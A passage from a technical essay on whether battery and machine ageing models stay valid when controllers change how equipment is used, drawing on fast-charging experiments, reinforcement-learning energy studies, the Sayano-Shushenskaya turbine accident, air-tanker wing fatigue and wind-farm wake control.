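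$$\left(\frac{20}{1.71}\right)^{1/z}\ \text{years}$$

This gives 12 years for $z = 1$, 27 years for $z = 0.75$ and 137 years for the square-root law. A knee could also end the battery's life much earlier. The paper estimates that the physics-based schedule would earn 70% more over the battery's life (€129 per kilowatt-hour compared with €76), but this estimate depends on the same straight lines.

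The cells in this experiment followed schedules fixed in advance, so the optimizer received no information about their true condition. The thesis also describes an attempt at a more realistic setup, a pack of 14 cells with its own inverter and protective electronics. The pack followed an optimized schedule for about two days, until a communication error stopped it. It never ran for more than a few days, which is far too short to measure ageing.

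### Choosing a charging protocol with real measurements

A controller can avoid some of these errors if measurements from real cells guide the search. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) searched for the least damaging way to charge a cell from empty to 80% in ten minutes. They used small commercial lithium iron phosphate cells designed to charge in 17 minutes.

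Each protocol had four steps with constant currents $c_1$ to $c_4$ (as C-rates), and each step added 20% of the capacity. The total time had to be ten minutes, or a sixth of an hour:

$$\frac{0.2}{c_1} + \frac{0.2}{c_2} + \frac{0.2}{c_3} + \frac{0.2}{c_4} = \frac{1}{6}$$

Three of the currents therefore determine the fourth. Each current could take only a limited set of values, which left 224 possible protocols. A cell lasts about 40 days under these protocols, so testing every protocol to failure on three cells, with 48 cells at a time, would have taken 560 days.

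The researchers shortened the testing in two ways. They stopped each test after 100 cycles, which took four days, and used a machine-learning model to predict the cell's total life from its voltage and capacity data. They had trained this model on an existing dataset of 41 cells of the same type, all cycled to failure. A second algorithm then chose the next 48 protocols, favouring those with a long estimated life and those whose life was still very uncertain. After four rounds, or 16 days, they had tested 185 cells. They estimated the lives of the 117 untested protocols from the results for similar ones.

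To check the outcome, the researchers cycled five new cells to failure on each of nine protocols, including the top three from the search and four based on earlier publications. In the table below, the estimated lives come from the paper's supplement, and the measured lives are averages over five cells.

| First three currents | Estimated life (cycles) | Measured life (cycles) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
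| 4.8C, 5.2C, 5.2C | 1,185 | 890 | 295 |
| 5.2C, 5.2C, 4.8C | 1,183 | 912 | 271 |
| 4.4C, 5.6C, 5.2C | 1,174 | 884 | 290 |
| 3.6C, 6.0C, 5.6C | 1,103 | 755 | 348 |
| 6.0C, 5.6C, 4.4C | 954 | 880 | 74 |
| 7.0C, 4.8C, 4.8C | 876 | 870 | 6 |
| 8.0C, 4.4C, 4.4C | 818 | 702 | 116 |
| 8.0C, 6.0C, 4.8C | 775 | 584 | 191 |
| 8.0C, 7.0C, 5.2C | 648 | 496 | 152 |

The search overestimated the life of every protocol, but it ranked them well. Its estimates put 33 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine protocols in the right order, which gives a Kendall rank correlation (a standard measure of agreement between two rankings) of 0.83. The top three protocols lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for the four from the literature.

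The protocols near the top of the ranking differed much less in testing than the estimates implied. The first protocol in the table was estimated to last 231 cycles longer than the one that starts at 6.0C, but it lasted only 10 cycles longer when tested.

The overestimates average 285 cycles for the three winners and 148 for the other six, which looks rather like the optimizer's curse. Attia, Grover and colleagues instead attribute them to the cells having aged in storage. The manufacturer packed the cells in 2015, and the final tests started about 20 months after the earliest tests on the batch used for training. When the researchers applied their prediction model to the first 100 cycles of the new cells, it overestimated their lives by 145 cycles on average. Selection can't explain that error, because these cells had no part in the search.

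The details of the storage explanation are less clear. The researchers argue that a lower starting capacity raises the predicted life, but the coefficient they list for starting capacity has the opposite sign. Older cells also start closer to the 80% limit, which would shorten their measured lives. Storage and selection may both have contributed, and nine protocols are too few to separate their effects.

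The search also found that the best protocols kept the current nearly constant, which a plating model would probably have missed. Engineers usually recommend lowering the current as a cell fills, because plating is more likely at high charge levels. But of the 75 protocols with the longest estimated lives, only ten never raised the current from one step to the next. Attia, Grover and colleagues suspect that heat did more damage than plating in these cells, since a steady current produces the least heat for a given charging time. They did not confirm the mechanism, and the search did not require it to be known.

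This approach worked because the measurements came from cells running the new protocols. Each test covered roughly a tenth of a cell's life, and the cell repeated the same charge and discharge throughout. A grid battery that cycles once a day would need more than three months for 100 cycles, and its schedule changes daily with prices. The prediction model also needed data from earlier cells that had run to failure under similar conditions, and such data may not exist for a new type of use.

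### Learned policies and simulated wear

Several recent studies train battery control policies by reinforcement learning and estimate wear only with a formula. If the same formula is also used to calculate the training reward, a good score does not show how accurate the formula is.

Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues included a reinforcement-learning policy in their comparison of controllers for home batteries. At the end of each simulated period, they subtracted the wear predicted by their depth-based law, described earlier, from the policy's reward. They then used the same law to score the policy. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, because all the controllers have the same goal, but it can't show whether a policy has learned a damaging pattern of use that the law doesn't penalise.

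*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more complete ageing formula with both calendar and cycle terms. It simulated a year in a house in Wellington, New Zealand, with solar panels, a heat pump, a home battery and an electric car. The learned policy cost NZ$3,266 over the year, against NZ$3,575 for a controller with hand-written rules. The policy's cost included NZ$746 for battery wear, calculated with a formula that was also part of the reward.

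The saving of NZ$309 depends on the formula predicting wear about equally accurately for both controllers. If the policy's true wear were 41% higher than predicted and the rule-based controller's were as predicted, the saving would disappear. In Reniers and colleagues' experiment, the linear model's forecasts differed from the measured losses by 18% and 40%, one too high and the other too low.

Yuan and colleagues also held the battery temperature at 25 °C all year, so the policy had no reason to avoid charging in the cold or when the battery was hot. For the car's battery, the cycle term in their ageing formula ignores the C-rate. The policy is "robust" in that it allows for unexpected driving behaviour. The researchers also tested it with errors in the forecasts of weather, solar output and prices, but none of this protects it against errors in the ageing formula.

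*Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned policy to coordinate a building's own battery with the electric cars parked there. The researchers report operating costs 38% to 40% lower than with a conventional optimizer. They estimate the cost of wear with separate semi-empirical ageing models for the two kinds of battery. They describe the method as validated in real commercial building environments, but a lower operating cost does not measure how much capacity the batteries lost.

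Such studies are more informative when they score the policy with a different measure from the one used to train it. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues, 2026) does this to some extent. It trains a policy to divide a grid operator's requests for power among several simulated batteries, using a simple reward at each step that encourages shallow cycles. It then evaluates the policy by rainflow counting, with damage that rises exponentially with the depth of each cycle. A policy that exploited a flaw in the training reward could therefore do badly in the evaluation.

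But both measures depend only on the depth of the cycles. Srinivasa and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out temperature, C-rate and average state of charge, but argue that cycling is a primary cause of wear in batteries that charge and discharge often. Their measure gives small cycles near 95% charge the same score as equally small cycles near 40%. A check with a second model can only find errors that the two models don't share. Even a much more detailed second model may not be enough, since Reniers's replay underestimated the loss in the revenue-only cells by four percentage points.

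## What has happened to other machines run outside their assumed duty?

Grid batteries are so new that few have completed their lives under optimized schedules. Hydropower turbines and aircraft have much longer service records, which include fatal failures after people changed how the machines were used.

### A hydropower turbine that began to follow demand

On 17 August 2009, a turbine cover broke loose at Sayano-Shushenskaya, a 6,400 MW hydropower plant in Siberia. Water threw the rotating machinery out of its pit and flooded the hall, and 75 people died.

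Sayano-Shushenskaya had ten 640 MW units and normally ran at fairly steady output, while another plant, Bratsk, handled most of the changes in the region's demand. JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009), a Japanese summary of the official findings, puts the usual split at 80% for Bratsk and 20% for Sayano-Shushenskaya. The hydropower engineer Frank Hamill, writing in International Water Power & Dam Construction in 2010, says Sayano-Shushenskaya did not normally follow demand at all.

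According to Hamill, the owner wanted a steadier grid frequency and ordered automated joint load control for its Siberian plants, where operators had previously set each unit's load by hand. The new system divided the power the grid needed among a plant's units and could change their loads by 30 MW a second. In early 2009, Unit 2 also received a new governor, which controls the flow of water through the turbine. The unit joined the joint control system that June.

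Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster* gives a timeline of the night before the disaster. On the evening of 16 August, a fire cut Bratsk's communication lines, and the regional dispatcher ordered Sayano-Shushenskaya to take over. At 23:14 the dispatchers started Unit 2, which had been in reserve because of its vibration, and assigned it to follow demand. They considered it the most reliable unit because it had recently been serviced. As the lead unit, it took the largest swings in load while the plant's total output varied between about 2,800 and 4,400 MW.

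### Why some power levels shake a turbine

In a turbine of this type, water enters through a ring of adjustable gates, turns the runner (the bladed wheel) and leaves through a draft tube below. At the power level that best suits the runner, the water leaves with little swirl. At partial load, the water is still swirling as it leaves and can form a rope-shaped vortex, which whirls around the tube and sends pressure pulses through the machine.

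The pulses do more harm if they match a frequency at which the water in the pipes naturally oscillates. Kurzin and Seleznev (2010), in *О механизме возникновения высокого уровня вибраций турбин Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС*, calculated natural frequencies for this plant at multiples of 2.41 hertz. The turbine turned 2.38 times a second, so any unevenness in the flow pushed the water at almost its natural frequency.

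At that night's water level, operators could run a unit at up to 265 MW or between 570 and 640 MW. The plant's rules called the band between 265 and 570 MW "not recommended" and prohibited anything above 640 MW. These limits came from tests on the full-size machines in the late 1980s, according to *Analytical-numerical analysis of closed-form dynamic model of Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant* (Kuznetsov, Yuldashev and Yuldashev, 2021). The designers' earlier tests on a scale model had shown none of the abnormal vibration that engineers found in the real turbines at very high power in 1988. Kurzin and Seleznev attribute the difference to the compressibility of water, which the designers had not taken into account.

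A unit that follows demand has to pass through the rough band whenever it moves between the two permitted ranges. Fedorov and Petrenya, who both sat on official commissions after the accident, give the most reliable count of these crossings in *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС* (2021). They report that Unit 2 crossed the band five times after 23:14 and failed during the sixth crossing. At 08:13 the unit was producing 475 MW, well inside the band, on its way down from about 600 MW. They also count 210 passes through such zones under group control, but do not state the period.

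### Cracks in the studs

Eighty steel studs, each 8 centimetres thick, fastened the turbine's cover to a ring fixed in the concrete. Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022), a summary of a talk by the turbine engineer Don Erpenbeck, reports that 41 of them had fatigue fractures, caused by repeated loads. Fedorov and Petrenya report that fatigue had cut through about 65% of the cross-section of the examined studs on average. Six others had undamaged threads, so they probably had no nuts on them when the cover came off.

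If a crack removes 65% of a stud's cross-section, the remaining 35% carries almost three times the original stress. Each further load cycle then does much more damage, so a joint with cracked studs can fail under a duty that a new joint would survive.

Most of this damage probably occurred before the last night of operation. If each turn of the shaft applied one stress cycle, Unit 2 went through about 77,000 cycles between 23:14 and 08:13, compared with about 28 million if it ran continuously from mid-March, when it returned from repair, to the end of July. With the stress-life exponent of 3 for welded steel, the night's stress cycles would have had to be about seven times as large to do as much damage as those four and a half months. Logged vibration rose by much less. It had been above 600 micrometres for a long time before the accident and reached 840 at the end. Vibration is only a rough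 guide to the stress in a stud, but the comparison suggests that the new duty broke a joint that was already close to failure.

The maximum permitted vibration was 160 micrometres. Power Magazine found that Unit 2's vibration had quadrupled since late April, while no other unit was above 200 micrometres. A new vibration monitor was working, but staff were not allowed to rely on its data because the plant had not formally accepted it. Erpenbeck instead describes operators turning off alarms that kept sounding. In both accounts, the machine kept running even though a measurement five times the limit was available. Russia's Investigative Committee blamed plant managers and monitoring staff for letting the unit run in this condition, and a court convicted seven of them in 2014.

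### What lifted the cover?

In its October 2009 report, the Russian safety regulator blamed the accident on heavy vibration, fatigue of the studs and poor maintenance. Hamill accepts that the studs were in bad condition but argues that their failure doesn't explain how violent the accident was.

He objects that the cover should have stayed in place even if the studs carried no load. While the turbine was running, he estimates, the weight of the machine pressed down on the cover with about 1,500 tonnes and the water's thrust on the runner added about 7,500. Water pressure under the outer edge of the cover pushed up with only about 2,000. Units 7 and 9 were also severely damaged, although nobody had reported comparable fatigue in their studs.

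Hamill proposes that Unit 2 suddenly lost its electrical load and its gates closed too quickly. The water already in the draft tube would have kept moving away from the runner, leaving a pocket of vapour, then rushed back and struck the cover. The standard formula for the resulting jump in pressure, expressed as a height of water, is

$$\Delta H = \frac{a}{g}\,\Delta v$$

where $a$ is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe, $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $\Delta v$ is the change in the water's speed. With $a = 900$ and $\Delta v = 8.5$ metres per second, the jump is about 780 metres of water. Over the 49 square metres of cover inside the gates, that is an upward force of about 38,000 tonnes. Eighty sound studs would break at about 23,000, so on this account even new ones could have failed.

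Hamill calls his explanation speculative. It requires the gates to have closed fully in less than about six seconds, and he suggests that staff had sped up the governors to follow demand better. Ten years later, in *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update*, he had still found no record of the governor settings.

Kurzin and Seleznev found that explanations based on a sudden blow did not fit the seismic records from instruments near the dam. These records show low-frequency oscillations about ten times stronger than normal roughly a minute before the cover came off. They suggest that the first broken stud let the cover leak, and that the oscillations then grew by themselves. Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes* also reports that the records show no hydraulic impact. It describes small vibrations 2.7 seconds before the failure, which investigators matched to the first nuts breaking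 off. Interfax's *Watchdog says broken turbine blade, generator gyration not causes of Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP* (2009) reports that the regulator's head rejected the impact theory eight days after the accident.

In its report, however, the regulator blamed additional varying loads without identifying their source. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest one possible source. In their mathematical model of the turbine, generator and governor, the interaction between these parts could produce vibrations without any outside disturbance. Simpler models of the same parts did not show this effect.

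The fracture surfaces are strong evidence of fatigue, but the trigger remains unknown. The regulator attributes the accident mainly to accumulated wear. But if Hamill is right, someone may have adapted the machine to its new duty in a way that exceeded an instantaneous limit, and even a perfect ageing model would not have prevented the accident.

### What the controller contributed

The joint load controller was conventional automation, not AI. It did not learn or search for profitable schedules, so the accident is not an example of an optimizer exploiting an ageing model. People also made the most important decisions, including the choice of Unit 2.

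The controller's task was to deliver the requested power, and its objective did not include wear. On the last morning it set Unit 2's output inside the rough band to meet demand, and the staff did not object. The battery controllers with no penalty for hours at full charge had the same gap in their objective.

The plant could probably have followed demand with far fewer crossings. Nine units were available that night. If $k$ of them run in the upper permitted range and the rest in the lower one, the plant can produce anything from

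$$570\,k \quad\text{to}\quad 640\,k + 265\,(9-k)$$

megawatts. With four units in the upper range, that is 2,280 to 3,885 MW, and with six it is 3,420 to 4,635. Two units crossing once each would therefore have been enough to take the plant from its lowest output that night to its highest. This ignores the dispatcher's other constraints and the inefficiency of running at low power, which Erpenbeck says also damages turbines. Still, a controller that counted each crossing as a cost would have had plenty of room to avoid them, and could have left the crossings to units that vibrated less.

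### Military aircraft that fought fires

Aircraft provide a case with no automatic controller. In 2002, two American air tankers, which drop fire retardant on forest fires, lost their wings in flight. One was a Lockheed C-130A, built as a military transport, and the other was a P4Y-2, a former naval patrol bomber. Another C-130A had lost a wing in 1994. All eight people aboard the three aircraft died.

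Fatigue had cracked the wings. Government Executive's *Burning Questions* (2004) reports cracks of 12 inches in the C-130A that crashed in 2002 and 21 inches in the P4Y-2. The 1994 aircraft had two cracks of just over half an inch each. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crashes. Its chair, Ellen Engleman Conners, said in *Testimony of Ellen Engleman Conners* that the P4Y-2's crack had grown up from the lower part of the wing's forward spar, its main lengthwise beam, where the wing joins the fuselage.

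The operators' maintenance programmes followed military standards, although the aircraft now flew low over fires and manoeuvred hard to drop their loads. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Lockheed C-130A Hercules near Pearblossom* reproduces the NTSB's findings on these programmes. Inspectors checked the aircraft for cracks but did not examine highly stressed areas of the wings more closely. The operator also lacked the engineering expertise to determine the stresses of firefighting and their effect on the aircraft's life. In effect, it had no ageing model for firefighting and kept using inspections designed for military use.

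The C-130A that crashed in 2002 was 46 years old, so firefighting was not the only source of its fatigue. The Los Angeles Times article *Aging Firefighting Planes Pose Risk, Officials Say* reports that the NTSB criticised inspection procedures for neglecting both the age of such aircraft and the severe stresses on them. The crashes alone cannot show how much age and stress each contributed.

In 1993, well before the crashes, the Interior Department and the Air Force wanted operators to follow the military's full technical orders and send aircraft for heavy overhauls. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed internally that the case had merit. The Forest Service and the operators objected because of the cost, and the FAA had imposed no extra requirements by June 2002, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

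The 1994 crash could have been a clear warning, but investigators did not at first attribute it to fatigue. Aviation Week's *Revising the Cause* reports that the NTSB changed its finding only after the two later accidents. In September 2002, the aviation agency ordered repeated inspections of the centre wing on all C-130As of this kind, with repair or replacement of any cracked part (Federal Register, 2002). The cracks had been large enough to find, so inspectors could have measured wear directly from them, even without a formula for firefighting loads.

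### A new duty checked in advance

Engineers can also study a change of duty before it causes damage. The power drawn by AI data centres can fluctuate several times a second, which can twist the shafts of nearby generators back and forth. *Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue from Data Center Load Oscillations* (2026) simulated this effect on two hydropower units at Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State. Each ran at about 80% of its rated power, with oscillations of 8.14 hertz in one and 6.26 hertz in the other.

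The study judged the shafts with the Goodman criterion, which takes account of both the steady stress in a part and the varying stress on top of it. In its usual form, the safety factor $n$ is given by

$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{\sigma_a}{S_e} + \frac{\sigma_m}{S_u}$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is the varying stress, $\sigma_m$ is the steady stress, $S_e$ is the varying stress that the material can withstand almost indefinitely, and $S_u$ is its breaking strength. A factor above 1 is safe under the criterion. The two shafts had factors of 5.9 and 3.8, so even in the shaft with the lower factor, both stresses could rise to 3.8 times their values before it reached the limit.

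This is much better evidence than the age of the last repair, but it comes from simulation and depends on the assumed material and damping. Hydropower units also damp such twisting better than steam and gas turbines do, so the result may not apply to those. The calculation covers only the shaft, and a check of the shaft would have missed the studs that failed at Sayano-Shushenskaya. The study recommends regular inspections and monitoring for cracks even though its safety factors are comfortable.

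### Wind turbines that redirect their wakes

Wind farms are beginning to use controllers that deliberately change the loads on turbines. A turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air, which reduces the output of the turbines behind it. In wake steering, the controller turns an upstream turbine partly away from the wind so that its wake misses the next one. In active wake mixing, it varies the blade angle rhythmically so that the wake breaks up sooner. Either method can raise the farm's output by running one turbine in an unusual way so that another produces more.

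When a turbine faces the wind at an angle, the load on each blade varies during each rotation. This variation can add to or partly cancel the variation caused by faster wind higher up, so turning the turbine left can affect fatigue differently from turning it right. The downstream turbine may benefit if the wake misses it completely, but if the wake covers half its rotor, each blade passes through alternating fast and slow air.

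Suppose wake steering raises the varying loads on a composite blade, with its stress-life exponent of about 10, by 10% and is active for 20% of the operating time. Miner's sum then grows by a factor of

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 1.32$$

and a calculated life of 25 years falls to 19. For a welded steel part, the same change reduces 25 years to about 23. These loads are invented, and steering in the favourable direction could lengthen the life instead.

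Wake mixing raises a different problem, wear in the bearings that let the blades turn about their own length. In moderate winds a conventional controller hardly moves the blades, because it keeps them at the angle that captures most energy. In one form of mixing, each blade swings back and forth about once per rotation. If the swing is 3 degrees either way and the rotor turns eight times a minute, each bearing travels

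$$4 \times 3 \times 8 \times 60 = 5{,}760 \text{ degrees an hour}$$

or 16 full turns, in conditions where it would otherwise barely move. Small repeated movements can also push lubricant out of the contact areas, so total travel may not capture all the wear.

Manufacturers certify a turbine's design with simulated load cases that assume a particular controller. These cases allow for some misalignment, since no turbine follows the wind perfectly. An owner who adds wake steering later needs to know whether the cases also cover deliberate misalignment of, say, 20 degrees for hundreds of hours a year. Wake mixing raises the same question about bearing travel, which the operator can calculate from the blade angles the turbine already measures.

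## When can a lifetime figure be trusted outside its test data?

Wind turbine certificates and predicted battery lifetimes both assume a pattern of use, which a new controller may change. Battery researchers disagree about how far a predicted lifetime still holds after such a change. Some would trust models of the battery's physics, some expect larger datasets to solve the problem, and others would not use any lifetime figure outside the conditions tested.

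### Does the physics carry over?

A chemical reaction obeys the same laws whatever schedule the battery follows, so a model of the reaction should keep working when the schedule changes. Slaifstein, Chandra Mouli and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Aging-aware Energy Management for Residential Multi-Carrier Energy Systems*, which presents their controller for a home with a battery, an electric car and a heat pump. They argue that empirical ageing models can only interpolate between tests, while physics-based models can also extrapolate.

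The single-particle model is one of the simplest physics-based models. Reniers (2019), in *Review and Performance Comparison of Mechanical-Chemical Degradation Models for Lithium-Ion Batteries*, sets out its equations. Each electrode is a single sphere, and lithium diffuses through it according to

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = \frac{D}{r^2}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\left(r^2\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial r}\right)$$

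where $c$ is the lithium concentration at distance $r$ from the centre and $D$ is the diffusion constant. The battery's current determines how fast lithium crosses the surface. The model then calculates each electrode's potential from the concentration at its surface, and the cell's voltage from the two potentials.

A second, much smaller current at the surface of the graphite builds the film. In one common form it is

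$$i_{\text{film}} = \frac{F\,c_s}{\dfrac{1}{k\,e^{-\alpha F\eta/RT}} + \dfrac{\delta}{D_f}}$$

Here $c_s$ is the concentration of solvent in the electrolyte, $k$ is the rate constant of the film-forming reaction, and $\eta$ is the gap between the electrode's potential and the potential at which the film starts to form. The film has thickness $\delta$, and $D_f$ is the diffusion constant of solvent within it. The two terms in the denominator act like resistances in series. If diffusion through the film limits the rate, the loss grows with the square root of time. If the reaction limits the rate, the loss is proportional to time and depends on the potential, and therefore on the charge level and current.

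These equations can take any current profile as input, which is their main advantage over a formula fitted to repeated cycles. Engineers can also check much of the model quickly, because voltage responds to current within seconds. Some evidence supports the ageing part too. In Reniers and colleagues' trading experiment, the physics-based forecast came fairly close to the measured loss.

Adding physics to learned models also seems to help. *Real-Time Physics-Aware Battery Health Monitoring from Partial Charging Profiles* (2025) estimated the health of cells below 85% capacity with an average error of 1.09%, compared with 3.35% for a purely data-driven model. *PiDDM* (2026) reports better predictions for the last 10% of a battery's life after training on the first 90%. Both results concern deeper ageing, not a new duty cycle.

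The main objection is that a physics-based model contains only the mechanisms its developers put into it. Slaifstein and colleagues included film growth and loss of electrode material but left out lithium plating because the available equation did not suit their solver. Their controller therefore has no term for the extra damage that fast charging does in the cold. The omission is not evidence that plating is unimportant in home batteries.

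The parameters are also hard to identify. Reniers found published values from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-16}$ for the rate constant of the film-forming reaction, and showed that many different models can fit a small dataset. For example, if a battery loses 4% of its capacity in a year at 90% charge, both versions of film growth can match this loss. If the graphite's potential is 50 millivolts higher at 30% charge and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the reaction is about 2.6 times slower there at 25 °C.

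| Bottleneck | 1 year at 90% charge | 10 years at 90% charge | 10 years at 30% charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion through the film | 4% | 13% | 13% |
| Reaction at the surface | 4% | 40% | 15% |

Keeping the battery at 30% saves no capacity under the first version and 25 points over ten years under the second. More frequent measurements in the first year would help to show which curve the loss follows, but measuring the effect of charge level directly requires cells stored at another charge level.

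In *The importance of degradation mode analysis in parameterising lifetime prediction models*, Li, Kirkaldy and colleagues (2025) fitted three physics-based models to data from commercial cells cycled between 70% and 85% charge at 10 °C, 25 °C and 40 °C. The first model included only film growth, the second added electrolyte dry-out, and the third had five mechanisms, including plating and cracking. All three matched the measured capacity to within 0.9% on average, and at 25 °C the simplest matched it best. Yet that model's estimate of the lithium lost was off by more than 40%, and it predicted no loss of electrode material, although the measurements showed some.

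The researchers then applied the models to cells that cycled between 85% and 100% charge. The five-mechanism model did well at 40 °C and less well at 25 °C, but failed completely at 10 °C. The two simpler models underestimated the ageing. The 10 °C cells differed greatly from one another, so poor data may explain part of the failure. No model could reproduce the two low-charge experiments the team tried, probably because the models omit wear in the electrode's silicon. A trading controller could easily change how a battery is used by more than these experiments did.

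Even the supposedly physical constants depended on the model. For the same cells, the fitted diffusivity of lithium in the film was 2.36, 1.20 and 0.98 (in units of $10^{-18}$ square metres per second) in the three models. The value more than halved when the modellers added other mechanisms, so it is partly a fitting coefficient. *Lithium-ion battery degradation* (O'Kane, Ai and colleagues, 2021), which supplied the equations for several parts of the five-mechanism model, also describes setting the parameters as a major challenge.

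A fast approximation of a physics-based model has the same weaknesses. Kharazian, Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues, in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Modeling of Battery Energy Storage for Grid Applications*, trained a simple linear model to imitate a physics-based one on three weeks of frequency-regulation signals. The linear model matched the physics-based one closely, but the physics-based model, which used ageing parameters from an earlier publication, predicted a capacity loss of about 11% by the end of the simulation at 0.1C. A real battery that aged at this rate would need replacing within two months. Madabattula has published simulated ageing data for training learned models, which will inherit any errors in the simulation.

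### Do larger datasets solve the problem?

Learned models generalise across datasets much better than they used to. In *Universal Battery Degradation Forecasting Driven by Foundation Model*, Chan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 public datasets with 1,704 cells and adapted a foundation model, a large model trained on many kinds of time series, to forecast battery capacity.

The researchers trained the model on sixteen datasets and held out the other four entirely: Luh and Blank's 228 cells, 242 lithium iron phosphate cells and packs that aged at seasonal temperatures, eight large cells for grid storage, and ten coin cells. On these four, the model was about as accurate as conventional models trained separately on each dataset, and in many cases more accurate. Among the seven methods compared, it never ranked below third on average.

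The comparison was demanding because the conventional models had trained on cells from the same datasets. But a held-out dataset can still contain conditions covered in training. The main chemistries in the four held-out sets also appear in the training data, which cover temperatures from −5 °C to 45 °C.

A more serious limitation for a controller is that the model forecasts only from a cell's past capacity. It doesn't take the future schedule as an input, so it would give the same forecast whether that schedule was gentle or harsh. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) describes a model that takes operating conditions as inputs, but it also needs data from up to 100 cycles of the new cell, which may take months to collect from a grid battery.

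A world model is closer to what a controller needs, because it predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Lim and See (2026), in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, trained one on 110 lithium iron phosphate cells, with the charging current as the action. Its average error in present capacity was about 0.6 percentage points on 14 test cells. One test cell fell to 90% of its capacity after 100 cycles, whereas the fastest-ageing training cell took 214. Every method they tried did worse on this test cell.

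Lim and See attribute this to the coverage of the data, not to a failure of the model. The distinction matters little to an operator whose controller wears out a battery quickly in a new way. One cell is weak evidence, but an earlier study, *Accurate battery lifetime prediction across diverse aging conditions with deep learning* (2023), found a similar problem in the opposite direction. Its model tended to underestimate the lives of long-lasting cells when the test data differed from the training data.

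Adding physical constraints did not solve the problem either. When Lim and See added several, including a rule that capacity should not recover, the error fell for cells between 95% and 90% of capacity but rose for cells between 90% and 85%.

The foundation-model and world-model results are compatible because a model can be accurate on most cells in an unfamiliar dataset and still fail on the most extreme one. An optimizer may well choose extreme conditions, so good average accuracy is not enough to make a lifetime figure trustworthy.

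### What does it cost to stay inside the tests?

The most cautious rule is to use no lifetime figure outside the tested domain. This would exclude almost every 20-year forecast, because most laboratory tests last only a year or two. A milder rule allows extrapolation in time but not to new duty cycles.

Even the milder rule costs money, because it would have excluded the physics-based schedule of Reniers and colleagues, which earned more than the conventional one with less wear. It would also have stopped an operator with only constant-current data from using the dynamic discharge patterns that made Geslin and colleagues' cells last longer. Kharazian and colleagues say that conservative control often prevents batteries from meeting the technical requirements of grid services, especially fast ones such as frequency regulation.

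Harsh laboratory tests can also make predicted lifetimes too short, which leads to oversized batteries, as Sulzer, Mohtat and colleagues point out in *The challenge and opportunity of battery lifetime prediction from field data* (2021). Suppose a battery must still hold 4 MWh after ten years. A designer who expects a 20% loss will install 5 MWh. If the loss in service is only 10%, 4.44 MWh would have been enough, and the owner has bought 12.5% more capacity than needed.

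The limits of the tested domain are also hard to define. A laboratory that tested slow charging at 0 °C and fast charging at 25 °C has covered both temperatures and both rates, but it has no data on fast charging at 0 °C. The domain therefore has to be defined by the combinations of temperature and charging rate that were tested.

The cautious rule is still a sensible default because it requires anyone who wants to extrapolate to justify doing so. Their evidence should come from tests that resemble the proposed change of use.

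### Which tests justify more trust?

Engineers should hold out whole operating regimes when they validate a model. Laboratories usually run several cells under identical conditions, and a random split puts some of these near-identical cells in the training data and others in the test data. *Early-Cycle Current Pulses Enable ML-Based Battery Cycle Life Predictions Across Manufacturers* (Sours, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) used 57 cells in groups of three. If a random fifth of such cells is the test set, about 97% of the test cells have at least one cell from their own group in the training data.

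Sours and colleagues found that random splits generally gave better predictions for this reason. For their main results, they therefore left whole groups, operating conditions or manufacturers out of the training data. For unfamiliar types of cell, the average error in the predicted life to 80% capacity was 230 cycles, while lives in the study ranged from 700 to 2,400 cycles. All the cells were cycled at C/3, so even these splits did not test predictions at a new C-rate.

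*Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how much accuracy can fall outside the training data. The researchers cycled 225 cells in groups of four and split them by test condition. The average error was 15.1% for conditions similar to the training data and 21.8% for conditions outside it. These figures come from different models, and the researchers chose the second because it extrapolated better, so the first model's accuracy must have fallen further outside the training conditions.

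Engineers should choose which regime to hold out based on what the controller is likely to do. If low electricity prices will make it charge hard on winter nights, they should leave out the coldest fast-charging cells, refit the model and use it to predict how those cells age. If the test data include no such cells, they can't run this check, and the model is untested in the regime that matters most.

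A model's rankings need to be checked separately from its absolute lifetimes. In the fast-charging search by Attia, Grover and colleagues, the predictions overestimated battery life but ranked the charging protocols well. Correct rankings are enough for a controller that picks the gentlest of several schedules. A controller that weighs wear against revenue needs accurate differences in wear, and a lender financing the battery needs its life in years.

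Comparing rival models is cheaper than testing more cells. An engineer can run a candidate schedule through several models that fit the existing data about equally well and see whether they agree. The two versions of film growth in the earlier table would disagree over charge level, and that disagreement would show which new test is most worth running. Agreement is less informative, because all the models may omit the same mechanism. Li, Kirkaldy and colleagues recommend checking models against measured losses of lithium and electrode material as well as capacity, a comparison that clearly separated their three models.

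Finally, an engineer should ask which ageing mechanism would dominate under the new schedule. A model can sometimes help answer this even if it has no equation for that mechanism. For example, lithium plating becomes possible when the graphite's potential falls below that of lithium metal, and the single-particle model already calculates the graphite's potential. A schedule that pushes the calculated potential below this threshold is a clear warning, but plating may still occur if the potential stays above it, because plating usually starts near the separator between the electrodes, and a model with one particle per electrode cannot represent such local differences.

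### Why are the error bars too narrow?

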